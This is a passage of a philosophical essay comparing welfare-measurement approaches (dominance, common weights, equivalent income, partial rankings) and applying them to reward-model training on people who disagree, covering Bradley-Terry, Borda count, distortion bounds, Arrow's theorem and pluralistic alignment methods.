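The conflict also affects comparisons between cultures. *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2007) found that dominance conflicts with even minimal respect for differences between communities' norms. If most people in one country had Ana's weights and most in another had Ben's, the four judgments would apply to a typical resident of each.

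A single person's rankings can also form a cycle. Pattanaik and Xu (2008), in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, borrow the example of a car buyer who gives comfort more weight when comparing two Mercedes and style more weight when comparing two Bentleys. If the buyer also prefers any car that is both more comfortable and more stylish, the same cycle can arise, with the Mercedes in Ana's place and the Bentleys in Ben's.

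### Common weights

The simplest solution is to drop the own-weights principle and use the same weights for everybody. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines income, education and health using the same weights for every country. Tungodden and Vallentyne note that donors increasingly use it to allocate aid.

If we give family life and achievement a weight of one each, Ben gets 11 for (9,2) and 5 for (2,3). The index implies he is much better off with the life he would turn down. Equal weights are also less neutral than they sound, because their effect depends on the units. If a researcher measured family life in units half the size, every family figure would double, and equal weights would count family life twice as much as before.

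Using the same weights for everyone favours people whose priorities resemble the index-maker's. Suppose Ana and Ben can each choose between two bundles of goods, (8,1) and (1,8). Ana gives the first good a weight of 10 and the second a weight of 1, and Ben does the reverse. Ana takes (8,1), Ben takes (1,8), and each has a life worth 81 by their own weights. If the index-maker shares Ben's weights, Ben scores 81 and Ana scores 18. She looks badly off, although she had the same options as Ben and chose well by her own weights. A government that wanted to raise her score might move her to (3,4). Her score would rise to 43, but the value of her life by her own weights would fall from 81 to 34.

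An index-maker may do all this without intending to. Someone who cares mostly about achievement may find Ben's weights natural, and may also have better data on careers than on families. Leaving a good off an index gives it a weight of zero, as the Human Development Index does with family and religion. Its makers can fairly say that they never meant to measure all of welfare, but a government that treats the index as a complete measure will neglect both.

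Surveying people and averaging their weights would only partly solve the problem. If nine people in ten have Ben's weights and one in ten has Ana's, the average weights are 1.9 for family life and 9.1 for achievement. The index then gives Ana about 24 for (8,1) and 42 for (3,4), which is still the reverse of her own ranking. Rawls suggested using the weights of a representative member of the worst-off group. Richard Arneson objected, in an argument Fleurbaey discusses, that people with unusual preferences could then complain that their well-being was measured by someone else's idea of a good life.

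A list theorist could answer that some weights are correct, and that Ben is therefore wrong about his own welfare. This answer is consistent and removes the circularity. But nobody has shown what the correct weights are, and some list theorists, such as Finnis, doubt that there is a single correct set.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy defend ignoring people's preferences in two kinds of case. The first is when there is no reliable information about them, as in countries where nobody buys or sells postgraduate education. The second is when the information exists but seems wrong to use. For example, a black market in kidneys shows how little money the poorest people would accept for a kidney, but few of us would want a measure of welfare to rely on that.

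### Equivalent income

Equivalent income uses each person's own weights, but it can violate dominance, the principle that someone with more of every good is better off. Suppose Ana and Ben both earn $60,000 and live far from their parents. A researcher asks each what salary would leave them just as well off if they lived nearby. Ana answers $25,000 and Ben answers $55,000. These are their equivalent incomes, and by this measure Ana is much worse off because living near her parents matters more to her. If she got a $2,000 raise and moved slightly closer to her parents, she would have more of both goods than Ben, but her equivalent income might still be far below his.

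Fleurbaey describes a more general method that needs no money. The researcher chooses a reference bundle, such as one unit of each good, and works out how many copies of it would be as good for a person as her actual life. Ana scores this bundle at 10 + 1 = 11, so her life with (3,4) is worth 34 ÷ 11, or about 3.1 copies. Ben also scores the bundle at 11, so his life with (2,3) is worth 32 ÷ 11, or about 2.9 copies. Multiplying all Ben's scores by a hundred would not change his result, because his score for the reference bundle would rise by the same factor.

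| Life | Equal weights for everyone | Ben's weights for everyone | Copies of (1,1) | Copies of (3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana with (8,1) | 9 | 18 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Ana with (3,4) | 7 | 43 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Ben with (2,3) | 5 | 32 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Ben with (9,2) | 11 | 29 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Each method gives every life one number, so none of them produces a circular ranking. Using equal weights conflicts with Ben's ranking of his own two lives, and using Ben's weights conflicts with Ana's ranking of hers. Using either reference bundle preserves each person's ranking of their own lives, but places Ana with (8,1) above Ben with (9,2), even though Ben has more of both goods.

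The comparison depends heavily on the reference bundle. With (3,1) as the reference, even Ana with (3,4) ranks below Ben with (2,3). The (3,1) bundle is mostly family life, which Ana values so highly that she considers about one copy of the bundle as good as everything she has. A reference bundle rich in family life can therefore make people who love family life look badly off, which is probably the opposite of what its designer would expect. Salary comparisons also depend on the reference chosen. If the researcher had asked about living far from one's parents instead of near them, Ana and Ben would both have answered $60,000 and counted as equally well off.

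Fleurbaey suggests that fairness can guide the choice. If Ana would rather have an equal share of society's resources than what she has now, and Ben prefers what he has, Ana is arguably worse off than Ben. This test works well for money and land, but less well for family life, which a government can't divide into equal shares.

Tungodden and Vallentyne object that no single reference bundle is neutral between all ways of weighing goods. They propose a different test, which applies to Ana and Ben because their weights are mirror images. Under this test, Ana with (8,1) and Ben with (1,8) are equally well off. Since Ben prefers (1,8) to (9,2), Ana with (8,1) is better off than Ben with (9,2). This seems fair to both, but Tungodden and Vallentyne admit that few pairs of people may match in this way, and the test can't compare the rest.

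Any measure that relies on people's own weights also has trouble with adaptive preferences. Someone who has been ill for so long that she no longer minds would give up little income to be healthy. Her equivalent income is therefore close to her actual income, and she appears better off than an equally ill neighbour with the same income who still wants badly to recover.

### Ranking only where the weights agree

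In *The Standard of Living*, Amartya Sen (1985) prefers to leave some comparisons between lives open. He starts from a partial ranking, in which one life ranks above another if it has more of some good and no less of any other. When each life has more of a different good, we need to know how important the goods are to rank them.

We can then rank further pairs without agreeing on exact weights. Ana and Ben both prefer (20,3) to (5,4). Ana scores them 203 and 54, and Ben scores them 50 and 45. Anyone whose weights fall between theirs would also prefer (20,3). Ana and Ben disagree about (8,1) and (3,4), so we leave that pair unranked. Sen calls this the intersection approach, because it keeps only the judgments that hold under all the reasonable weights.

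This is an appealing way to respect disagreement, but it can lead to contradiction even though it makes fewer judgments. Brun and Tungodden (1998) show in *The indexing impasse*, published in 2004 as *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, that the approach still conflicts with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences. Because all reasonable weights favour a life with more of every good, the approach ranks (3,4) above (2,3) and (9,2) above (8,1), whoever is living those lives. These are the two dominance judgments in the circle, and the other two come from Ana's and Ben's own weights. Sen thought the approach could take us "quite a distance", but Tungodden and Vallentyne reply that it takes us too far.

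Sen's defenders could avoid the circle by leaving Ana's own two lives unranked as well, since Ben's weights rank them differently from hers. But the ranking could then no longer support Ana's judgment that (8,1) is better for her than (3,4), which hardly anyone who respects her weights would dispute. They could instead apply dominance only to people who have the same weights, but then the method could not compare people from cultures with different priorities, even when one of them had far more of everything.

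Measuring capabilities instead of actual lives doesn't help either. Fleurbaey extends the result to sets of options. Suppose Ben can choose (9,2) or anything with less of both goods, and Ana can choose (8,1) or anything with less of both. Ben has the larger set, but it is badly suited to what he wants. Fleurbaey grants that giving someone a badly suited set of options may be less bad than giving her a badly suited life, because she still has some choice, but he thinks people's preferences should count when we compare their options.

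### Goods without a common unit

All these scores depend on people being able to measure family life and achievement in a common unit. Natural-law philosophers such as Grisez deny that they can. If these philosophers are right, Ana can't say that family life matters ten times as much to her as achievement, and there are no correct common weights for an index-maker to find.

The circle can still arise without the scores, because it only requires that Ana is better off with (8,1) than with (3,4), and that Ben is better off with (2,3) than with (9,2). Tungodden and Vallentyne don't assume that anyone can measure welfare in units, or that a person can rank every pair of lives.

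Ranking one good above all others doesn't remove the problem. Suppose Ana and Ben both rank worship first, as Oderberg does, and worship equally often. They can still disagree about family life and achievement. Sen's version of dominance also still applies, because it requires only more of some goods and no less of any.

If Ana's two lives are incomparable, the fourth judgment no longer holds and the judgments no longer form a circle. But equivalent income is then much less precise. Ana might be sure that her life is better than five copies of a reference bundle and worse than nine, but have no view about anything in between. If Ben's range ran from six to eight, nobody could say which of them was better off. A partial ranking fits this better than a single number, but it will be consistent only if enough pairs of lives are incomparable to remove every judgment that completes a circle.

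## Training one AI model on people who disagree

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so one trained on everybody's judgments ranks many pairs of answers that a cautious partial ranking would leave unranked.

There is still a good case for training one model on people who disagree. A shared model is simpler to build and test than a separate model for each culture, and the training counts each judgment equally, whoever made it. Developers also need no theory of welfare. They don't have to decide whether worship is a basic good, because they only count which answers people pick. If raters disagree because some misread an answer, pooling their judgments is clearly right, since the mistakes tend to cancel out. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that the method has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. The harder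 cases are those in which raters understand both answers but disagree about what matters.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B has the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' actual picks most probable. When the developers then train the AI system on these scores, they usually penalise it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

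The formula treats disagreement as noise. If 60% of raters always pick A and 40% always pick B, the fitted scores describe a single person who picks A 60% of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical" user.

### A majority with less at stake

Suppose raters compare three answers to the woman with the job offer: advice to take the job, advice to stay, and an even-handed summary of both sides. Most raters slightly prefer the advice to take the job, but a large minority strongly prefers the advice to stay.

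| | Take the job | Set out both sides | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for 60% of people | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Value for 40% of people | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Share preferring it to each rival, added up | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Fitted score | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |

"Stay" has the highest average value, because the 60% lose little from it and the 40% gain a lot. But suppose people always pick the answer they value more, and the developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair. "Take the job" then gets 60% of the picks against each of the other two answers, so its shares add up to 1.2. The fitted model ranks it first and "stay" last, the reverse of the order by average value.

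The averages assume that values are comparable between people, so that 1.0 means as much in one group as in the other.

The reward model can't work out these averages, because a pick shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Suppose the 60% valued the three answers at 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and the 40% valued them at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. "Take the job" would now average 0.92 and "stay" only 0.40, yet every rater would make the same picks as before. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that when people always pick what they value more, no method can be sure of recovering the order of average values from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Without information about how strongly people feel, siding with the 60% is a reasonable guess, but it is wrong in the table's example because the minority has far more at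 stake.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's picks but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is. They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay. Training on their picks makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This saves the majority a little time but may leave poorer students unaware that they could afford college.

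Developers can at least detect hidden context in their data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that learns a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Some comparisons in their dataset were about helpfulness and others were about avoiding harm. In one version of the model, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when it was trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, 77% when it was trained only on the harm comparisons, and 53% when it was trained on both. A similar drop after pooling raters from two countries would be a sign that the raters wanted different things, though it would not show what those things were.

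### The Borda count

The fitted model ranks answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that orders options by the average share of voters who prefer each one to a rival. Halpern and colleagues prove this for a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, must equal its actual average. In the job case, the model predicts that 57% will prefer "take the job" to "set out both sides" and 63% will prefer it to "stay". The true figure is 60% in both cases, so the individual predictions are wrong but their average is right. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

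This rule tends to favour compromises. Suppose the 40% ranked "set out both sides" first, "stay" second and "take the job" last. "Set out both sides" would then get 40% of the picks against "take the job" and 100% against "stay", for a total of 1.4. It would beat "take the job", which still has 1.2, although 60% of people rank "take the job" first. Critics of the Borda count complain that it favours bland answers. Here the bland answer might be what a wise friend would give, or it might just avoid the question.

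The minority in the original case could exploit this by pretending to prefer "set out both sides" to "stay". If they all did so, they would get an answer worth 0.5 to them instead of one worth nothing. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport. Paid raters who never see the finished model may not bother, but an organised religious or political group might.

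The result also depends on which answers the developers include. Language models often produce the same advice in several wordings. If the compromise case contained four near-identical versions of "take the job", and raters split evenly between them, each version would total 2.7 and "set out both sides" only 2.6, so the winner would change even though no rater had changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

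Many developers clean the data by replacing the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the compromise case, "take the job" beats both rivals by 60% to 40%, so it would win and the minority would have no influence.

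### How much value a shared model can lose

Gölz and colleagues define a trained model's distortion as the highest average value any policy could achieve, divided by the average value the model achieves. A distortion of 1 means no policy could do better, and higher numbers are worse. In the job case, the distortion is 0.88 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.5. They rate a training method by the highest distortion it produces across all possible populations.

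They also assume that people choose somewhat randomly. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own values, multiplied by a number β that measures how reliably they pick what they value more. Some randomness surprisingly helps, because inconsistent picks carry some information about strength of feeling that perfectly consistent picks don't. If β is 5, members of the 60% pick "take the job" over "stay" only 73% of the time, because they hardly mind which they get, while the 40% pick "stay" 99% of the time. "Stay" then gets 56% of all the picks between the two, and the fitted model ranks it first. If β is 20, the 60% pick "take the job" over "stay" 98% of the time, and the model ranks "take the job" first again.

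Some loss is unavoidable all the same. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 1.1 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. Their proof uses a population like the following. One answer out of a great many is worth 1 to 20% of people and nothing to the rest. Every other answer is worth nothing to that 20% and 0.1 to everyone else. With β at 5, the special answer gets almost exactly half the picks against each rival, and so does every other answer. Its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08, so it is 2.5 times as good, but nothing in the comparisons distinguishes it. An answer that speaks to a small religious minority could easily be in this position.

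RLHF can do worse than this minimum. If developers set no limit on how far the trained model can move from the original, its worst-case distortion is at most the square of the minimum, or about 6.4 when β is 5. With a limit, Gölz and colleagues found cases where the distortion grows exponentially with β. In their example, raters almost always compare each of two answers with a third that the original model rarely gives. The limit then forces a choice between the first two, whose scores reflect how they did against the third rather than against each other.

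Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers people compared and those the model tends to produce. Without the mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. A summary of the paper for general readers concludes that RLHF does not usually break down merely because people differ. This is the best technical defence of the shared model, and it comes with practical advice to collect comparisons of answers that the model actually gives. But it defends only average performance, and a model can do well on average while regularly giving one group answers that the group finds worthless.

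Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves the minimum. It drops the scores and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. This policy may choose at random among several answers. The method does not help in the job case if people pick consistently, because it would still choose "take the job", which beats both rivals by 60% to 40%.

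Better questions might help more. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out what types of people there are and how strongly they feel. The time someone takes to choose also gives some information about their preferences.

### Unanimous preferences that a model can reverse

The Borda result assumes that every answer can have any score. Real reward models have to score answers nobody has compared, so they calculate scores from an answer's features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that when the score is a weighted sum of features, Bradley-Terry training can violate two axioms, or minimum requirements. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A must score higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on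 all pairs fit together into one ranking, and the model can produce that ranking, it must do so.

A simplified version of their construction works for the job case. Suppose the model sees two features, how strongly an answer encourages the woman to go and how much practical help it contains:

- "Take the job" has 2 units of encouragement and 1 of help.
- "Set out both sides" has 1 of each.
- "Stay" has 0 of each.

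The 60% like both features equally, while the 40% dislike encouragement and don't care about help. These preferences produce the same rankings as before, so the best-fitting scores are still evenly spaced, 0.27 apart. The step from "stay" to "set out both sides" adds a unit of encouragement and a unit of help, and the step from there to "take the job" adds only a unit of encouragement. Because both steps raise the score by the same amount, the model assigns 0.27 to each unit of encouragement and zero to help.

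A new version of "stay" might have −0.1 units of encouragement and 0.2 of help. The 60% prefer it to the old version because −0.1 + 0.2 is positive, and the 40% prefer it because it is less encouraging. Yet the model scores it at −0.027, below the old version's 0. Ge and colleagues show that a model can reverse a unanimous preference like this even when its training data include that comparison.

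Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail with two more flexible kinds of formula, polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with a single layer of units, of any width, between input and output. They also show that weighted sums satisfy unanimity in an idealised case where the comparisons are spread evenly over every direction in which answers can differ, though majority consistency can still fail. Ge and colleagues had already designed a different rule that satisfies both axioms, provided a weighted sum can represent each rater's ranking.

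Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that condition and let each answer's score deviate from the formula only as much as the axioms require. These corrections exist only for answers in the data, so the deployed model can't use them. On one real dataset, their method still reduced violations by 16% compared with ordinary training.

These results matter less for large groups, because thousands of people from different countries will rarely be unanimous about anything. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as honesty and helpfulness. The networks in their proof also have only one layer between input and output, while real reward models have many. The results show that standard training doesn't guarantee against reversals, but nobody has shown that reversals are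 common in practice.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 as proof that an AI system can't be aligned with humanity as a whole. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works whatever rankings people have.
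2. It always produces a complete and consistent ranking.
3. If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A and B.
5. No single person always gets their way.

Majority voting on each pair of answers fails the second condition. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers, from best to worst, "take the job", "set out both sides", "stay". Another third rank them "set out both sides", "stay", "take the job". The rest, who dislike answers that don't take a side, rank them "stay", "take the job", "set out both sides". Two-thirds of raters then prefer "take the job" to "set out both sides", two-thirds prefer "set out both sides" to "stay", and two-thirds prefer "stay" to "take the job". *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) discusses such majority cycles as one of the problems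 for AI developers. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so the fitted model gives all three answers the same score.

The Borda count fails the fourth condition. In the compromise case, "set out both sides" beats "take the job" only because "stay" is in the data. If the developers remove "stay", "take the job" wins 60% to 40%.

Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect way to build a shared model from rankings alone, and a similar theorem covers rules that only have to choose one winner. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if we know how strongly people feel and can compare those feelings, because ranking answers by average value then violates none of the conditions that matter. The obstacle in that case is the missing information. Majority voting also avoids cycles and always gives a consistent ranking if the answers run from "go" to "stay" and each rater prefers answers closer to their own view.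 Arrow didn't show that all imperfect rules are equally bad. His theorem also doesn't explain the reversals that Ge and colleagues found, since every standard voting rule respects unanimity.

### Counting people or counting cultures

A shared model gives every judgment equal weight, but someone still has to choose whose judgments to collect. In the job case, the Borda count ranks "take the job" first if the first group makes up more than half of the raters and "stay" first if it makes up less. A small change in recruitment can therefore reverse the advice everyone gets. Ranking by average value is less sensitive, since "stay" ranks first until the first group exceeds 83% of the raters.

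In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that whose values count is a question of governance that engineers can't settle alone. This seems right about recruitment. A company that hires whoever is cheap, available and fluent in English has chosen to give some people's values more weight than others', even if nobody there thinks of it that way.

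The most obvious principle is to count each person equally. Suppose 70% of people in a country of 80 million would choose "take the job" over "stay", but only 20% would in each of two countries of 10 million. If developers recruit in proportion to population, "take the job" gets (0.8 × 70%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 60% of the picks and wins. If they recruit the same number of people from each country, it gets (70% + 20% + 20%) ÷ 3, or about 37%, and loses. Recruiting equally from each country gives a person in a small country eight times the influence of a person in the large one.

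Giving raters from underrepresented traditions more weight than their numbers is hard to justify if a judgment is something like a vote, a claim that the system should serve the rater's own values, but easier if it is evidence about what makes a life go well. The ten-thousandth rater from one country probably repeats what the others learned from the same schools and religious teaching, whereas the first few from a different tradition may know of a good that everyone else has overlooked.

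The worst difficulty with counting cultures equally is deciding what counts as one culture. If Catholics and Protestants are two cultures and Sunni and Shia Muslims are one, Christians get twice the weight of Muslims. This is the same problem as with near-identical answers, but applied to groups of people. Weighting cultures equally also doesn't help dissenters within each culture, and people in the same country often disagree about family.

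Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, simulated a small version of this choice, using centuries in place of cultures. Simulated raters from different periods, including the sixteenth and twenty-first centuries, got equal numbers of seats on a jury that voted on an AI system's answers. Both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. With such a jury, anyone can see how many seats each group has and argue about it, which is much harder when each group's weight depends on who happened to be hired as a rater.

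I would count people equally for most purposes and use extra raters from small cultures mainly to find answers and reasons the developers have missed.

 

Changing the weights only changes which group gets an answer it dislikes. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. In their example, there are two equally large groups and two answers, each worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other. With equal weights, giving everyone the same answer, or the same random mixture of the two, has an average value of 0.5, while giving each group the answer it prefers has an average value of 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, a method that used group membership reduced the distortion for the worst-off group from 1.28 to 1.08.

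## Alternatives to a single set of learned values

If a shared model gives some groups answers they dislike, developers can stop looking for one set of answers. Pluralistic alignment covers methods that try to represent differing values in an AI system and not average them away. In 2024 the computer scientist Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it, which Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, summarise:

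- Overton pluralism: the system gives the whole range of defensible answers to a disputed question. (The "Overton window" is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.)
- Steerable pluralism: users, or whoever deploys the system, choose the perspective from which it answers, within safety limits.
- Distributional pluralism: the system's answers vary in the same proportions as the answers of some population.

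Matching the population would be a strange way to advise the woman with the job offer. Since 60% of raters put "take the job" first and 40% put "stay" first, the system would tell her to take the job 60% of the time and to stay 40% of the time. She could ask twice and get opposite advice for reasons that have nothing to do with her. The method makes more sense for a researcher who wants to predict survey results.

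Showing her the range of answers would help her more, because she would read the case for going, the case for staying and perhaps a reason she hadn't considered. But someone has to decide which answers are defensible, and a fair summary of them all may leave her no closer to a decision.

Steering a model toward a particular perspective would let a religious user ask for the advice that someone of her faith would give. Developers can do this by describing the user to the model, or by connecting a general model to small models trained for particular communities, a design called Modular Pluralism. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that this design lets developers add a community without retraining the general model. But steering works badly if the system guesses which perspective the user wants. She may be asking a machine because she already knows what her church thinks.

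### Protecting the worst-served group

Maximin training, short for "maximise the minimum", keeps one shared model but trains it to raise the average score of whichever group of people is doing worst. Developers first estimate separate scores for each group.

In the job case, "take the job" is worth nothing to 40% of people, while "set out both sides" is worth at least 0.5 to everyone and "stay" at least 0.8. Maximin training would therefore choose "stay", whereas the averaged model chose "take the job". If the system could vary its answers, it would do slightly better by setting out both sides a third of the time and answering "stay" the rest, which gives each group an average of 0.83.

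The appeal is that a majority with little at stake can't outvote a minority with a lot at stake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a related idea for judgments about harm, which gives all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. It also suggests choosing raters from the people a harm would affect, partly because those people tend to know more about it.

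However, maximin training takes no account of a group's size, so it can lower the average value considerably for a small gain to a few people. Suppose a third group, 1% of people, gets little from any of the answers: 0.3 from "take the job", 0.2 from "set out both sides" and 0.1 from "stay". If everyone has to get the same answer, maximin training switches from "stay" to "set out both sides". This gives the third group 0.1 more, but the average value falls from about 0.87 to 0.73. Developers also have to decide what the groups are and find out how much each answer is worth to each group, which they can't learn from ordinary picks.

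### Principles that people could accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim, however the preferences are combined. They point out that raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want for their own lives, so raters are already applying a standard for how an assistant should behave. The researchers want the people with a stake in each kind of AI system to negotiate such standards openly, with one set for self-driving cars, for example, and another for personal assistants. Their view is a form of contractualism, on which a principle is justified if nobody affected could reasonably reject it.

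The philosopher Iason Gabriel similarly argued in 2020 that developers need principles that people with different beliefs can regard as fair. They don't need the true moral theory, which they could not persuade everyone to accept anyway. Human rights are one candidate, since they may have the kind of overlapping consensus that Nussbaum claims for her list. But rights against violence and interference, which have wide support, give little guidance about what an assistant should recommend. Rights to goods such as health care and education give more guidance but have less support.

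For a personal assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the ideal of a good one, which knows that some choices are hard and that some options may not be comparable. It helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better. It could tell the woman what flights home cost, ask who would look after her parents if one of them fell ill, and find out whether there is a congregation like hers near the new job.

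This proposal is attractive because people who disagree about the good life may still agree about how an adviser should behave. But an assistant that stays agnostic about hard choices has to recognise which choices are hard. Most people would want it to speak up if the woman were about to leave her family for a job she hated and money she didn't need. To tell that case from the original one, the assistant needs some view of what makes a life go well.

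### Recording people's reasons

A reward model has no record of why a rater picked "stay". In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose to fix this with "thick models of value", structured records of what people value, why they value it and how their values fit together. They think a written principle such as "be helpful" isn't enough, because a system can interpret it in too many ways. A student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam might get the answers, a refusal or an explanation of the concepts, and each could count as helpful.

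Their main example is a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues call moral graph elicitation:

1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response.
2. The method keeps the considerations that people value for their own sake. It filters out slogans and mere means to an end.
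3. Participants compare pairs of values and judge whether a person who moved from one to the other would become wiser in that situation.
4. An algorithm combines these judgments into a graph and finds the values that participants consider wisest.

Some participants first gave responses like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they talked about giving the girl chances to consult mentors with more life experience, and ways to connect her choice with her faith and conscience. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans considered the process and its result fair.

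In the job case, such a record could keep the system from telling a woman whose parents are dead to stay for their sake. It might also show that two raters who picked opposite answers both cared about a daughter being able to help her parents, one by visiting and the other by sending money.

But the interviews may change people's values as well as record them. Someone who cites the Bible may mean that God has settled the question and the girl should obey. "Connect her choice with her faith and conscience" is a different view that many secular people would find easier to accept. Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which limits the form of what people say but not the content. The comparison works for political slogans, which can stand for many different concerns, but less well for a person who values obedience itself.

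### Flourishing and a floor

Laukkonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, criticise most alignment research for aiming only to prevent harm. They want AI systems to also help people flourish, as users and communities define flourishing for themselves. A user could authorise an assistant to hold her to her long-term goals, much as a client asks a lawyer to use judgment as well as follow instructions. The assistant would remember what she cared about over months or years, and researchers would test whether it helped her grow or made her dependent on it.

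Suppose the woman told her assistant in January that she wanted to see her parents every week, and in March she is excited about the salary abroad. If she had asked it to, the assistant could remind her of what she said in January. Laukkonen and colleagues call this consented guidance, and they would consider it paternalistic if the developers had chosen the goal for her. But her consent doesn't determine which goal the assistant should serve if she has changed her mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's values sometimes change without becoming better or worse informed, and then there is no obvious reason to prefer the old values or the new ones.

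Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, worry about the opposite problem, that people's values are often bad and that an AI system faithful to them would entrench corruption, prejudice and false beliefs. Some of their evidence is weak. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that people often get jobs through personal connections, but this shows that the practice is common, not that people approve of it. Better evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that accepting a bribe is never justifiable.

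Kazeev and Phan therefore propose that no preference may override factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The system aims for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but it may not break these limits to succeed. For example, it can help write a persuasive sales pitch but can't invent a testimonial. If every available answer would break a limit, it refuses.

Above the floor, they want AI systems to follow local custom in language and manners, and in advice on questions where reasonable people differ, such as how much weight to give to the individual and to the group. They call career guidance that assumes individualism when the user is a collectivist "incompetent, not principled". So the floor leaves the woman's choice open but rules out some ways of influencing it. The assistant may not tell her that her parents will be fine if it has no idea, even if the lie would lead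 her to the better choice.

### Leaving a devout family

The woman with the job offer can choose her own adviser, but some people use an assistant that someone else has configured. For example, a nineteen-year-old who has stopped believing and wants to leave his devout parents' home might ask the assistant on the family's account what he should do, when his father has set it to answer according to the family's religion.

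Steering by community could silence the son. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a market in which a parent buys a homeschooling package of values from an educational charity, or an online community sets the limits for the AI systems its members use. They rely on the freedom to "fork and exit", so people who dislike a group's version can copy it, change it and leave. This protects people well if they can leave easily, but the son has no money of his own and needs help to leave.

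The other pluralistic methods can fail him in the same way. If the system draws its range of defensible answers from his community, that range may not include leaving. If it matches his community's answers and 95% of members would tell him to stay, he'll hear the other view about one time in twenty. Maximin training helps only if the developers count people who want to leave as a group. Suppose they group people by religion, and the advice to stay is worth 1 to 95% of his community and 0 to the rest. The community's average is 0.95, so it looks very well served.

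Defenders of community steering reasonably reply that a secular default steers people too, and that if every assistant treats leaving as the natural choice for a doubter, small religious communities will struggle to survive. The doubter's parents may also know better than he does how much he would miss his family, since people who leave a close family often underestimate this. And many members want advice from within their tradition, so a developer who refused to provide it would be overriding their wishes.

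This is a good reason to let communities offer their own versions of an assistant, but a weak reason to let them stop members from switching. Laukkonen and colleagues want both "individual users and communities" to keep control and don't say whose choice should prevail when they conflict. The son's choice should prevail on a question about his own life. Other members lose little, because they can keep the religious setting. Okin's worry about a group's powerful members is another reason not to let the father's choice bind the whole household.

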